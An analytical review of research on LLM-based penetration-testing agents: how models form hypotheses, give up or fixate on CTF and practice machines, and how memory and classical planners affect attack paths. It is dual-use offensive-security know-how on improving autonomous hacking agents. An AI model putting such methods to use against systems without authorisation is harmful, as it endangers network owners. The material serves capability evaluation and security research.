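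A test by the security researcher Sean Heelan shows how often a reasoning model produces the right hypothesis when it can't test anything. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of file-sharing code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The code contained a memory flaw that Heelan had found by hand. The prompt named the type of flaw to look for and asked the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Heelan ran it 100 times:

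- o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan doesn't break down their other runs.

Heelan calls this a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. But if the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 8 against 3 would occur by chance about one time in five. The models also come from different companies, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training in particular.

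At a rate of 8%, 20 independent runs have an 81% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Those runs would also produce five or six false alarms, and in this experiment no program was checking the reports. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But its other reports included a real, similar flaw that nobody had known about. Heelan then reread the earlier reports. In some of them, o3 had noticed that the obvious repair for the known flaw was insufficient, which Heelan had overlooked, and in others it had made the same mistake as Heelan.

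### More hypotheses, better ones or more patience

Researchers have mostly studied what reasoning adds to this cycle by using games, where they know the right answer and can record every guess. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines items in pairs to discover up to 720 others. Within 500 turns, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 had 177 items on average, compared with 42 for human players and 35 for the conventional model GPT-4o.

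The conventional models tended to pick items they had rarely used and, unlike people, gave almost no weight to whether an item would open up many further combinations, while o1 considered both factors. Prompting GPT-4o to explore more creatively and avoid repeats brought it to 43 items, which was not a statistically significant gain. This looks like good evidence that o1 formed better guesses, but reasoning training alone can't explain its lead, because DeepSeek-R1 only came close to the human level. o1 may also simply have remembered more of the game's recipes, which are easy to find online.

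Newer studies look more closely at how models choose their tests, building on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. But the rule was any three rising numbers, and only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow. If a guess is too broad, only a triple that fits it can expose the error. Similarly, a hacking agent that thinks a flaw affects only the search page has to attack other pages to find out whether the flaw is more widespread.

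*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories of words, chosen so that a player's first guess would usually be too narrow. The best reasoning model tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of 100 games, and the best conventional model solved 41%. Conventional models used 66% to 82% of their tests to confirm their current guess, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every conventional model, so long reasoning was not enough by itself.

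The quality of the guesses also mattered. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter, when the actual rule was about meaning.

These comparisons are between different models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the same Qwen3 models on the number game with thinking mode off and on. Each played 80 games of up to 45 turns.

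| Model | Games solved, off → on | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, off → on | Average turns to a correct guess, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 | 5.0 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 | 3.0 → 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 | 4.9 → 10.8 |

Thinking helped every model find more rules, even though each made fewer attempts to disprove its own guess. The models must have either drawn better guesses from the feedback or kept revising usefully for longer. Better choice of tests can't explain the gain, given those fewer attempts, and neither can a larger number of tests, since the limit was 45 turns in both modes. The last column seems to support the explanation that they kept revising for longer, but it covers only solved games. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that the average may have risen because the thinking models also solved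 harder rules.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Strong reasoning models try to disprove their guesses more often than conventional models do, but enabling extended reasoning in a smaller model doesn't produce this behavior. It may come from scale or from other parts of training.

Smaller models can also try to disprove their hypotheses when prompted. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models to pick a property of their last test and try its opposite. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 61%, and its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests rose from 0.14 to 0.54. With thinking off, its success rate rose only from 33% to 36%. A harness could give a hacking agent the same instruction, though nobody in these studies tried it on a security task.

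Other work also suggests that choosing tests is the weak part. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents had to infer hidden equations by experiment. Asking them to state a hypothesis helped only one model consistently, but several improved when their own exploration was replaced with tests that varied one quantity at a time. Training may make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an environment agents discovered when they had no task. A small model's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks with the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used.

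On this evidence, reasoning models form better hypotheses than conventional ones, and they may also pursue them more patiently. None of these studies reports how many distinct hypotheses a model considered before it acted, so it is unclear whether reasoning models also form more hypotheses. Counting hypotheses in transcripts would need care, because a model's stated reasoning may not match its actions. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which experiments to run next, and a second model read their reasoning and rated how strongly each one intended to explore. For reasoning models, this rating had no correlation with how novel or rare their chosen experiments were. The correlation became positive once the models had a tool that estimated the uncertainty of each option.

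## Stopping too early and committing too early

In the login example, an agent with only one hypothesis could either give up or keep guessing once the standard password failed. Giving up would be premature termination, which means ending a run while useful options and budget remain, whether by quitting or by claiming a result. The guessing comes from premature commitment, which Deng and colleagues blamed for 16% of failures. The obvious advice is to keep going to avoid premature termination and to try something else to avoid premature commitment, but an agent that follows either too far can fall into the other fault.

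### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose an agent has 40 actions and two possible approaches, exactly one of which works. It gives the first approach a 60% chance of being the right one. Each action on the right approach succeeds with probability 5%, actions on the wrong one never succeed, and a failure looks the same either way. The chance of success within $n$ actions on the right approach is then $1 - 0.95^n$, which gives these results:

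| Rule | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| First approach for 10 actions, then give up | 24% |
| First approach for all 40 actions | 52% |
| First approach for 5 actions, second for 35 | 47% |
| First approach for 20 actions, second for 20 | 64% |

The agent in the top row succeeds more than twice as often when it is told never to give up. It still fails in 48 runs out of 100, and in 40 of those it has used the whole budget on the wrong approach. If these failures were sorted by cause, premature termination would disappear and premature commitment would largely replace it. Splitting the budget evenly between approaches works better. But an agent that switches after five failures does worse than one that never switches, because it often leaves the right approach too soon for it to work.

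PentestGPT v2's difficulty score helped on the Falafel machine by moving the agent away from cracking hashes, but on PlayerTwo it made the agent give up on the correct service after three probes.

### GPT-4 repeated itself and o1 stopped

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made an early comparison of the two faults in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers read failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and gave each run one label.

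| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated incorrectly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

o1 repeated failed actions less and abandoned tasks more, though the difference in abandonment is only suggestive. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide about 0.2% of the time for repetition and about 7% of the time for abandonment.

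The table's figures are also shares of failures, and o1 failed fewer tasks than GPT-4. Its rate of repetition per task must therefore have fallen even further than the table suggests. Abandonment made up a larger share of o1's failures, but because o1 failed less often, that doesn't by itself show that it abandoned more tasks. METR reports that recent models completed about half of the tasks. If o1 failed half of them, GPT-4 would have had to fail about 97% for the two models to have abandoned tasks at the same rate. That is unlikely, so o1 probably abandoned more tasks overall. METR cautions that o1's failures came from harder tasks and that the pattern may be specific to o1.

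The two models also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time. For o1, which seemed to struggle with tools and feedback, METR used a harness that had the model draft a plan and then six possible commands, three of which ignored the plan. The model scored all six, and the harness ran the best one. A harness that keeps offering alternatives to the plan could reduce repetition even without reasoning training. METR also noticed better recovery from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, a conventional model that ran in the same simple harness as GPT-4. Reasoning training may have contributed to the drop from 12 to 2, but it isn't the only possible cause.

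The abandonment row has a different problem, which is that it combines two faults. METR's definition includes submitting an answer without checking it, and the researchers say agents often did this before they had looked at all the relevant code or information. An agent that reads half the files, settles on an answer and submits it has committed too early and, as a result, stopped too early. Both faults are recorded in the same row because each run gets only one label.

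Other transcripts from the same study show early commitment in every model tested. In one task, the instructions mentioned a manual for a programming interface, but the agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the manual only after an error. On a puzzle with a file in an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies the encoding.

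### Success at the first submission

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports what looks like an inability to recover from a wrong answer. The lab tested 18 models, three of them with thinking mode both on and off, on 40 puzzles from the CyBench collection. Each of the 21 configurations had one run per puzzle, with at most 15 rounds of interaction and three chances to submit a flag. Of the 840 runs, 90 succeeded, 83 of them with the first flag submitted. The lab concludes that agents generally can't find and correct their own errors, and that after a failure they either drop the approach entirely or repeat it.

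The count supports a weaker conclusion. An agent can try and reject several ideas before it submits anything, so its first submission may not come from its first approach. A flag usually has a recognisable format, so an agent that has found it seldom needs a second submission. The conclusion also depends on how many runs continued after a wrong first flag, which the count leaves out. The seven later successes would be a recovery rate of 14% if 50 runs continued, but only 1.4% if 500 did. The 83 also combines runs with and without thinking mode, although the lab found that thinking raised several models' scores.

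The lab's division of the failures by how they ended is more useful. Some agents ended their runs prematurely by using up their three submissions on wrong flags. The lab calls this a "confident yet flawed" style and found it mostly in mid-to-high capability models such as Qwen-2.5-72b. Others used up their 15 rounds without finding a solution, including strong models such as o4-mini on the hardest puzzles. Fifteen rounds is less than a third of the 50 steps that Bouchari and colleagues allowed, so an agent could easily reach the limit while sensibly changing its approach.

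The later version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the finding that agents either succeed on the first try or fail to debug and change strategy. Its summary of the puzzle experiments gives no new counts, so it does not replicate the finding. The models originally tested are from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer agents can apparently learn from a failed attempt if someone shows it to them, as Fujiwara and colleagues did with the logs of failed runs.

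### How nine models ended their runs

*Reveree* has the best evidence on stopping because it compares models in the same harness and records why each run ended. It tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, which involve working out what a compiled program does. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. A planner directed one or more executors, which ran the tools. Each run had a budget of $3 and a limit of 30 planner rounds. Four of the models also ran under three alternative prompts.

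Across all conditions, 852 runs failed. Half ran out of money, 25% gave up, 19% reached the round limit, and the rest ended in tool errors or timeouts. These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | How its failed runs ended |
|---|---|
| Codex | Gave up 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | Budget 73%, gave up 24% |
| GPT-5 | Budget 69%, round limit 26%, gave up 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Budget 95% |
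| Claude Opus 4.7 | Budget 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Round limit 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool errors 37% |

Codex, OpenAI's model for programming, looks like a clear case of premature termination. Under the default prompt, it got through an average of 62% of the stages of the analysis, more than any other model, yet it solved the fewest puzzles, 45%. Opus 4.7 solved the most, 62%, but got through 56% of the stages. In the Codex transcripts they read, the researchers found that it used tools competently and wrote working scripts but failed to turn them into a flag.

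### Where understanding broke down

The researchers divided reverse engineering into eight stages to measure how far each run got. A program checked the stages that leave a mechanical trace, such as running a disassembler. A language model judged the stages that require understanding by reading the transcript without seeing the run's result, and it had to quote evidence for every stage it credited. It agreed with an experienced reverse engineer on 53 of 60 such decisions and was stricter in six of the seven disagreements. However, the engineer was one of the researchers and labelled only 15 runs.

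On NYU-CTF, solved and unsolved runs differ most in the middle and later stages:

| Stage reached | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the file type | 100% | 99% |
| Mapped the program's structure | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Named the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| Stated what a correct input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
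| Built a program to find that input | 81% | 54% |

Failed agents understood the program's branches as often as successful ones, but they were much less likely to recognise the algorithm. The researchers therefore identify comprehension as the bottleneck.

The last two rows also bear on premature commitment. In 54% of the unsolved runs the agent built a solving program, but in only 19% had it stated the conditions the program had to meet, so in at least 35% it started building without showing that it understood the requirements. The same subtraction gives at least 32% for the solved runs, so building before the analysis was complete was about as common in success as in failure. The judge may have missed some understanding that the agent did not state, particularly at this stage, where the judge's agreement with the engineer was lowest. Still, there is no sign here that starting on the solution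 early made runs fail.

Repetition separates the outcomes better. The researchers measured it with Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(\text{solved} > \text{failed}) - P(\text{solved} < \text{failed})$$

Delta is the probability that a randomly chosen solved run has a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one, minus the probability that it has a lower value. For the share of repeated commands, delta was between −0.36 and −0.48, so, ignoring ties, the failed run repeated itself more in 68% to 74% of such pairs. Failed runs also reanalysed the whole program from scratch more often, while successful ones moved from analysis to building a solver. But the median failed run on NYU-CTF took 12.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 for the median solved run, and longer runs have more earlier commands to repeat. Some of the repetition may therefore be a result of failing to find the answer rather than a cause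 of the failure.

### What persistence and more money changed

The researchers then tried to fix each model's apparent problem. They told Codex to persist, and gave Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 more money or more rounds. The table gives the results as numbers of runs, converted from the published percentages.

| Change | Failures retried | Now solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex told to persist | 47 | 7 |
| Codex told to persist and not to give up | 41 | 4 |
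| Opus 4.7, budget raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5, budget raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-5, limit raised from 30 to 50 rounds | 9 | 1 |

Most of the retried runs failed again in a different way. Codex stopped giving up but reached the round limit, while GPT-5, given more rounds, reached its spending limit. As in the invented example, one fault replaced another, but persistence helped much less here. The researchers infer from the low success rates that the agents lacked competence more than resources.

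Even these small gains may be luck. *Reveree* made only one attempt per condition and did not rerun any failures unchanged for comparison. Bouchari and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest roughly how often such reruns would succeed. Their agent solved 12 of 30 tasks in all three attempts, 7 in one or two, and 11 in none. If the outcomes came in random order, 15% to 18% of failed first attempts would have been followed by a successful second one. The 10% to 15% in *Reveree* is no higher, although the tasks and harness were different.

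The conclusion that resources matter little may not apply to other kinds of tasks. When Fujiwara and colleagues let agents retry unsolved binary exploitation puzzles with twice the time limit, Claude Code solved 5 of its 17 and Codex CLI solved 7 of its 12. The agents had usually found the flaw already, so extra time probably helps more when an agent understands its target.

Advice aimed at premature commitment had mixed results too. One of the alternative prompts told the planner to keep a ledger of established facts and open hypotheses. On NYU-CTF, this raised the success rates of Opus 4.7 (from 48% to 55%) and Codex (from 28% to 31%) but lowered those of GPT-5 (from 39% to 34%) and GPT-5.4 (from 34% to 27%). Each change is a difference of only two to four puzzles. A prompt that asked for an explicit thought before every action raised all four models' success rates, by 2 to 12 percentage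 points. With that prompt, agents checked candidate answers more often and repeated the full analysis about a third as often.

Higher reasoning effort gave no consistent benefit. On a subset of the NYU-CTF puzzles, Opus 4.7's success rate fell from 52% at low effort to 45% at the highest setting. Codex and GPT-5 did worst at medium effort and best at the highest setting. Codex solved 35% at the highest setting, compared with 24% at its default.

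### Model, prompt or budget

Much of the variation in voluntary stopping comes from the model. With the same harness and dollar budget, Codex gave up in about half of its runs and GPT-5 in about one in a hundred. Both are OpenAI reasoning models, so a long chain of thought doesn't by itself make an agent quit early, and o1's behaviour in METR's sample can't be generalised to all reasoning models. Newer versions don't necessarily persist longer either, since voluntary stopping rose from 2% to 24% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

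But instructions can change how readily an agent gives up. Codex kept working when told to, though it rarely solved the puzzle. Incentives can similarly affect when people give up. METR paid human contractors to attempt its tasks, and the payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or to quit and move on to a task with better expected earnings. The researchers think this, rather than a lack of skill, caused many of the human failures. Likewise, an agent's readiness to quit is poor evidence of how much it could have done.

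The budget mainly determines what happens to agents that don't quit. The same dollar limit can allow different numbers of actions. GPT-5.4 reached it after 129 executor turns and GPT-5 after 177.

Telling an agent never to give up on a puzzle wastes money at worst. Shanghai AI Lab gave agents such an instruction in a second experiment, in which they had up to 150 steps and some targets were services without a known weakness. The prompt described passivity as a failure and instructed agents that were stuck to propose a new strategy. Many still got stuck investigating the services without a known weakness, and could miss a weakness that they had exploited when it was presented alone. The lab didn't run the same agents without the instruction, so the instruction may not have caused these problems, but it evidently didn't help agents judge when to leave a host alone. On a live network, every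 host may be secure, and an agent that isn't allowed to stop can't report that it found nothing.

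## Planning a path of attack

An attack path is a route through a graph. The nodes are states of access, such as being able to run commands on a web server as an ordinary user, and the edges are actions that lead from one state to the next. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and effects, which hold afterwards. Logging in to a database server, for instance, requires a valid password and a network connection to the server, and its effect is access to the data.

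Suppose an agent has ordinary access to a web server and wants the data on a separate database server. It could exploit a flaw that gives it full control of the web server, or it could read the website's settings file, which contains the database password. The shortest path to the data starts with the file, because the agent needs the password to log in to the database. Full control may seem more valuable, since reading the file gives no new access by itself.

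### Attack graphs

Programs could draw attack graphs long before language models could hack. MulVAL (2005) starts from a list of facts about a network and a set of rules, such as "if the attacker can reach a service with a known flaw, the attacker can run commands on its host". It applies the rules until no new facts follow, and the chain of rules that led to a given fact is an attack path. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting: Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) points out that an auditor can trace every step of such a path back to the facts that support it, which is hard to do with a language model's plan.

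MulVAL's reasoning is monotonic, meaning that it never withdraws a fact it has derived. This saves a lot of work, because fifty yes-or-no facts about a network can combine in $2^{50}$ ways, or about $10^{15}$, but MulVAL has to derive each fact only once. However, its graphs can't show one attack ruling out another, for example by locking an account or crashing a service.

MulVAL and classical planning also need the facts in advance. In classical planning, a related method, a general-purpose search program receives the facts, the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a version for network attacks that takes the hosts and their connections as given. A network's owner can supply such a list, but it may still be misleading. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of attack planning for cyber-defence exercises, notes that MulVAL relies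 on existing vulnerability data without checking that anyone can exploit the flaws.

### Scouting and acting

An outside attacker sees only the part of the graph that it has uncovered so far, so it has to spend some of its actions on finding out what else is there. The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The attacker holds a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the network, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation. With $n$ actions left, the value of the best plan is:

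$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\, r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{n-1}(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the immediate gain expected from action $a$, $o$ is an observation that might follow, and $b_{a,o}$ is the revised belief. The second term is the value of the attacker's position after the action, averaged over the possible observations. A scan gains nothing immediately, so all of its value comes from the second term.

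How much an agent should scout depends on its action budget as well as the network. Suppose exactly one of ten hosts has a weakness. Checking a host takes one action and reliably shows whether it is the weak one, while attacking a host takes five. With 15 actions, an agent that attacks at random can try three hosts and has a 30% chance of success. An agent that checks first needs at most nine checks, because if nine hosts are secure the tenth must be the weak one, so it finishes its attack within 14 actions. With only five actions, a single check would leave too few for an attack, so the best plan is to attack a host at random, with a 10% chance of success.

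Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, write that POMDPs are hard to use on real networks because the computation grows very quickly with the size of the network, and because realistic probabilities that a scan or an exploit will work are hard to obtain. Other researchers have planned as if the network were fully known, which makes the computation easier but leaves no reason to scout. Policies can also be trained by reinforcement learning in simulators, but *AEGIS* reports that they transfer poorly to real environments.

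A language model doesn't need a list of states or a table of probabilities, and it can read the output of almost any tool. But it may give no weight to the second term of the equation.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which in effect leaves out the second term. The policy scores each available action by how good it looks as a next step and takes the highest-scoring one. A greedy agent on the web server would probably take full control and skip the settings file.

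Their proof starts with an agent that scores action A above action B in some situation. They then construct an environment in which A leads to a dead end and B leads to a state where the next action earns a reward $M$. The greedy agent takes A and earns nothing, and because $M$ can be any size, its loss has no limit. Beam search, which keeps several candidate routes open, doesn't solve the problem if it ranks the routes by the same scores, because the environment can contain enough decoys to push B off the list. An agent that simulates one step further finds the reward and chooses B.

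The main experiments use questions whose answers lie several links away in a database of connected facts. The agent starts at the subject of the question and chooses which link to follow at each step. It works within a portion of the database that always contains a route to the answer, and it can see all its options. The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link. Single-step choice and beam search rely on immediate scores, while the lookahead method simulates two steps. FLARE, the team's own planner, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has a model score each route as a whole. It then takes one step and plans again.

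| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Found the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

On ComplexWebQuestions, one of the three question sets, average accuracy rose from 60% with single-step choice to 72% with FLARE. FLARE's remaining failures were more often loops or premature stopping.

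The trap column exaggerates the difference between the methods, because traps are defined partly by the same score the single-step agent uses to choose. A trap is a step that has one of the highest immediate scores but leads somewhere much worse than an alternative. The recovery rates are better evidence. When the researchers forced the first step, all methods did about equally well after a correct step and all failed after a trap.

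Mistakes in hacking are usually easier to recover from. An agent that takes full control of the web server can still read the settings file afterwards, so it wastes some actions but can still get the data. The proof applies more directly when a bad first action locks an account or crashes a service.

The best reply to the argument is that a score for the next step can account for later rewards. If the score equals the whole bracket in the equation above, taking the highest-scoring action at every step is the optimal policy. The proof avoids this case by fixing the scores first and then choosing an environment in which they are wrong. In an appendix, Wang, Wu and colleagues use the same method to prove that a planner looking $k$ steps ahead can miss every reward if each one comes one step beyond that limit.

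Reasoning training should push the scores towards long-run value, because it rewards the final result rather than individual steps. A long chain of thought can also include the lookahead itself, such as the observation that full control of the web server would still leave the database locked. The experiments provide little evidence on whether this works, because the main ones used Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are not reasoning models.

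The closest comparison uses a text game about household tasks. A GPT-4o mini agent completed 61.3% of the tasks with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think completed 77.4%. If the last two figures come from the same 200 tasks, they differ by less than one task. The researchers credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, but they don't name its underlying model, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that long-horizon tasks require a separate planner.

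### The University of Virginia study

Hacking transcripts offer more direct evidence about planning than questions or household games. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT at the University of Virginia. In the original harness, a person carries out the model's commands. For this harness, the team ran Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, on university computers. The newer harness runs without a person and used Claude Opus 4.8 at a very high reasoning setting. In this harness, one copy of the model, the Supervisor, selects a task, another carries it out, and an ordinary program checks the results and records them in a database.

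Both systems attacked three public practice machines. For Bob and Tr0ll, the researchers used published solutions to prepare a checklist of 14 subtasks for each machine. They credited a subtask only when the transcript contained direct evidence of it. They made no checklist for Metasploitable 2 because it has many independent weaknesses and no set path.

| Machine | Kimi K2.5, old harness | Claude Opus 4.8, new harness |
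|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved 5 of 5 | Solved 3 of 3 |
| Bob | Solved 0 of 1 (7 subtasks) | Solved 3 of 3 (14 subtasks each) |
| Tr0ll | Solved 0 of 2 (9 and 7 subtasks) | Solved 3 of 3 (14 subtasks each) |

The striking difference has many possible causes. As Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge, the model, harness, degree of autonomy and memory system all changed together. Either model may also have seen solutions to these machines in training. The results include only three failed runs by Kimi, and the team excluded runs that ended in a crash, a provider refusal or an exhausted budget while the agent was still making progress.

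The researchers mainly wanted to know what stops agents on longer attacks. A common answer is that agents lose track of earlier findings. The new harness stores everything, but the Supervisor sees only an extract that includes six recent observations and four recently closed tasks. The researchers therefore added a memory layer of notes on what the agent had already examined, which the Supervisor could consult before ordering more scouting. The table gives averages over two or three runs.

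| Machine | Supervisor decisions, without → with notes | Cost, without → with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3.0 → 3.0 | $0.82 → $0.79 |
| Bob | 9.3 → 9.0 | $5.99 → $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 9.0 → 6.3 | $3.60 → $3.04 |

The Tr0ll figures look promising, but individual runs vary widely. On Bob, runs without notes cost between $1.84 and $10.28. The agent never repeated a scouting task with the same objective on any machine, with or without notes, so the notes had no repeated work to prevent. They couldn't have raised the success rate either, because every run without them succeeded.

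In the old harness, the team tried the notes only on Metasploitable 2, which Kimi always solved. The average number of reasoning cycles stayed at 2.4, but the time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds because the model had to write the notes itself. The researchers didn't try them on Bob or Tr0ll, where Kimi got stuck. The study therefore shows that the memory layer slows short attacks, but it hardly tests whether it helps on long ones.

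### Three stalls and a longer machine

The case for planning as the limit rests on the runs that failed. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed Kimi's three stalled runs and found fixation in all of them:

- On Bob, the agent could already run commands on the machine. It spent about six cycles on variations of one way to gain higher permissions and never found the login details that would have worked.
- In the first Tr0ll run, it found a file whose name was the password, but it took the decoy text inside the file for the password. About ten cycles of guessing logins followed.
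- In the second Tr0ll run, it repeated its scouting for about two-thirds of the time, as if it had forgotten the earlier results. It then found the address of a web page, mistook it for a location in a program's memory, and was still following that lead when the run ended.

The researchers conclude that the agents had useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. That fits the first Tr0ll run well. In the second, the agent also forgot a lot, though its final error was of a different kind. In both runs the agent also misread what it had found, which Deng and colleagues would probably count as a capability gap rather than a planning failure.

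To see how a stronger agent fails, the team ran Claude Opus 5 three times on Enigma, a Hack The Box machine with a much longer chain of steps. Each run was limited to 60 Supervisor decisions, with the memory layer off. All three reached the limit without gaining a foothold. Of the 56 to 59 tasks in each run, one was initial discovery, 24 to 26 were enumeration and 27 to 32 were tests of possible weaknesses. Two of the final records contain no exploitation attempts, and the third contains four, all unsuccessful. One run had to resume after the target crashed, and the restart erased an exploitation task the agent had already selected.

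The agent returned to the same two exposed services 20 to 25 times per run, each time with a different objective and in response to new evidence. Lovelace and colleagues infer that the Supervisor was dividing the problem into ever smaller tasks and had not forgotten anything. In the ten-host example, this would be like checking hosts until too few actions remain for an attack.

Another possible explanation is that the agent never found a weakness it could exploit. The researchers identify the evidence that the agent failed to use in Kimi's stalls, but they don't do so for Enigma. If the agent never found such evidence in Enigma's case, the fault lay in the scouting or the tests, and more exploitation tasks would have achieved little. The harness may also encourage small steps, because the Supervisor can add only one task per decision and must select it immediately.

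### Memory or planning

The agent could have had a memory problem on Enigma even though it repeated no tasks. Suppose it finds a username early in a run and a login page 40 tasks later. If the username is no longer in the Supervisor's extract, the Supervisor can't connect the two, but it may never repeat the task that found the username. Counting repeated tasks, as the study does, would miss this kind of loss. Lovelace and colleagues propose running Enigma again with the memory layer on, which would be a much better test than the three shorter machines.

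Deng and colleagues did find gains from memory. When they added a database of hosts, login details and other findings to PentestGPT v2, its completion rate on XBOW rose from 77% to 85%. It also took over 12 of 13 machines instead of 11, and 4 of 5 hosts on the GOAD network instead of 3. All runs used GPT-5.2 with thinking on. The planner they had added just before brought gains of similar size.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a first reliable memory can be valuable even if a second one adds nothing. Before Deng and colleagues added the database, their agent apparently kept only a sliding window of recent text, so it could permanently lose a password. The Virginia agent already had a database, and the notes were a second way to reach its contents.

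In the Deng study, the gain of one machine is within the variation that the team reports between trials, and the gain of one host is equally weak evidence. The eight-point gain on XBOW is more substantial, but those puzzles are so short that there is little to forget. Memory may have helped there by keeping clutter out of the prompt, since the same component also chooses which findings the model sees.

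Peng and colleagues also call memory management a key factor, after comparing 13 specialised harnesses running the same model. On a puzzle that required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain, and explicit records of earlier findings seemed to help. But the harnesses differ in much more than memory, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of memory either.

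The Virginia team's claim that planning matters more than memory is plausible for Kimi's first Tr0ll run, where the agent had just seen the clue, but it remains a guess for longer attacks. Researchers could test it by restarting a stalled run with all the relevant findings in the prompt but no hint of how they fit together. If the agent then succeeded, its problem would have been memory, whereas if it stalled again, it would be unable to plan with what it had.

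### Giving agents a classical planner

A separate planner should help if poor planning is what limits these agents. Wang, Shi and colleagues built one after watching Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, attack practice targets. The agent kept switching approaches rather than fixating on one. It would search for an exploit in one collection, switch to another, download a script and then abandon it for an unrelated idea. It scanned every port of a target in one session but only the 1,000 most common ports in another.

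Their system, CheckMate, stores the plan outside the model. It has a library of predefined actions with preconditions and effects, and each round of an attack goes through the same steps:

1. The planner checks whether the known facts allow a complete path to the goal. If they do, it carries out that path.
2. Otherwise it lists the actions that are possible now, and a language model picks one.
3. An agent carries out the action.
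4. A program or a language model translates the output into new facts for the planner.

The last step lets a classical planner work with incomplete information about the target. In the earlier example, reading the settings file would add the fact that the agent has the database password, and the planner would then find the path to the data.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 small targets, each a single vulnerable application. CheckMate obtained an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts, and they report an improvement of more than 20% in success rate over Claude Code. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate took 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68 on average, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. It was also more consistent. In a test that gave each task three attempts, Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks.

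These results are good, but the planner may not be the only reason for them. CheckMate also had ready-made commands for specialised tools, and tool documentation alone had improved the original PentestGPT considerably. The targets offer few long paths, so the test provides little evidence about attacks across several hosts. Until the planner has a complete path, a language model still chooses the next action, and it could choose as greedily as before. At that stage, the planner adds a reliable record of known facts and available actions, so it serves as memory as much as a planner.

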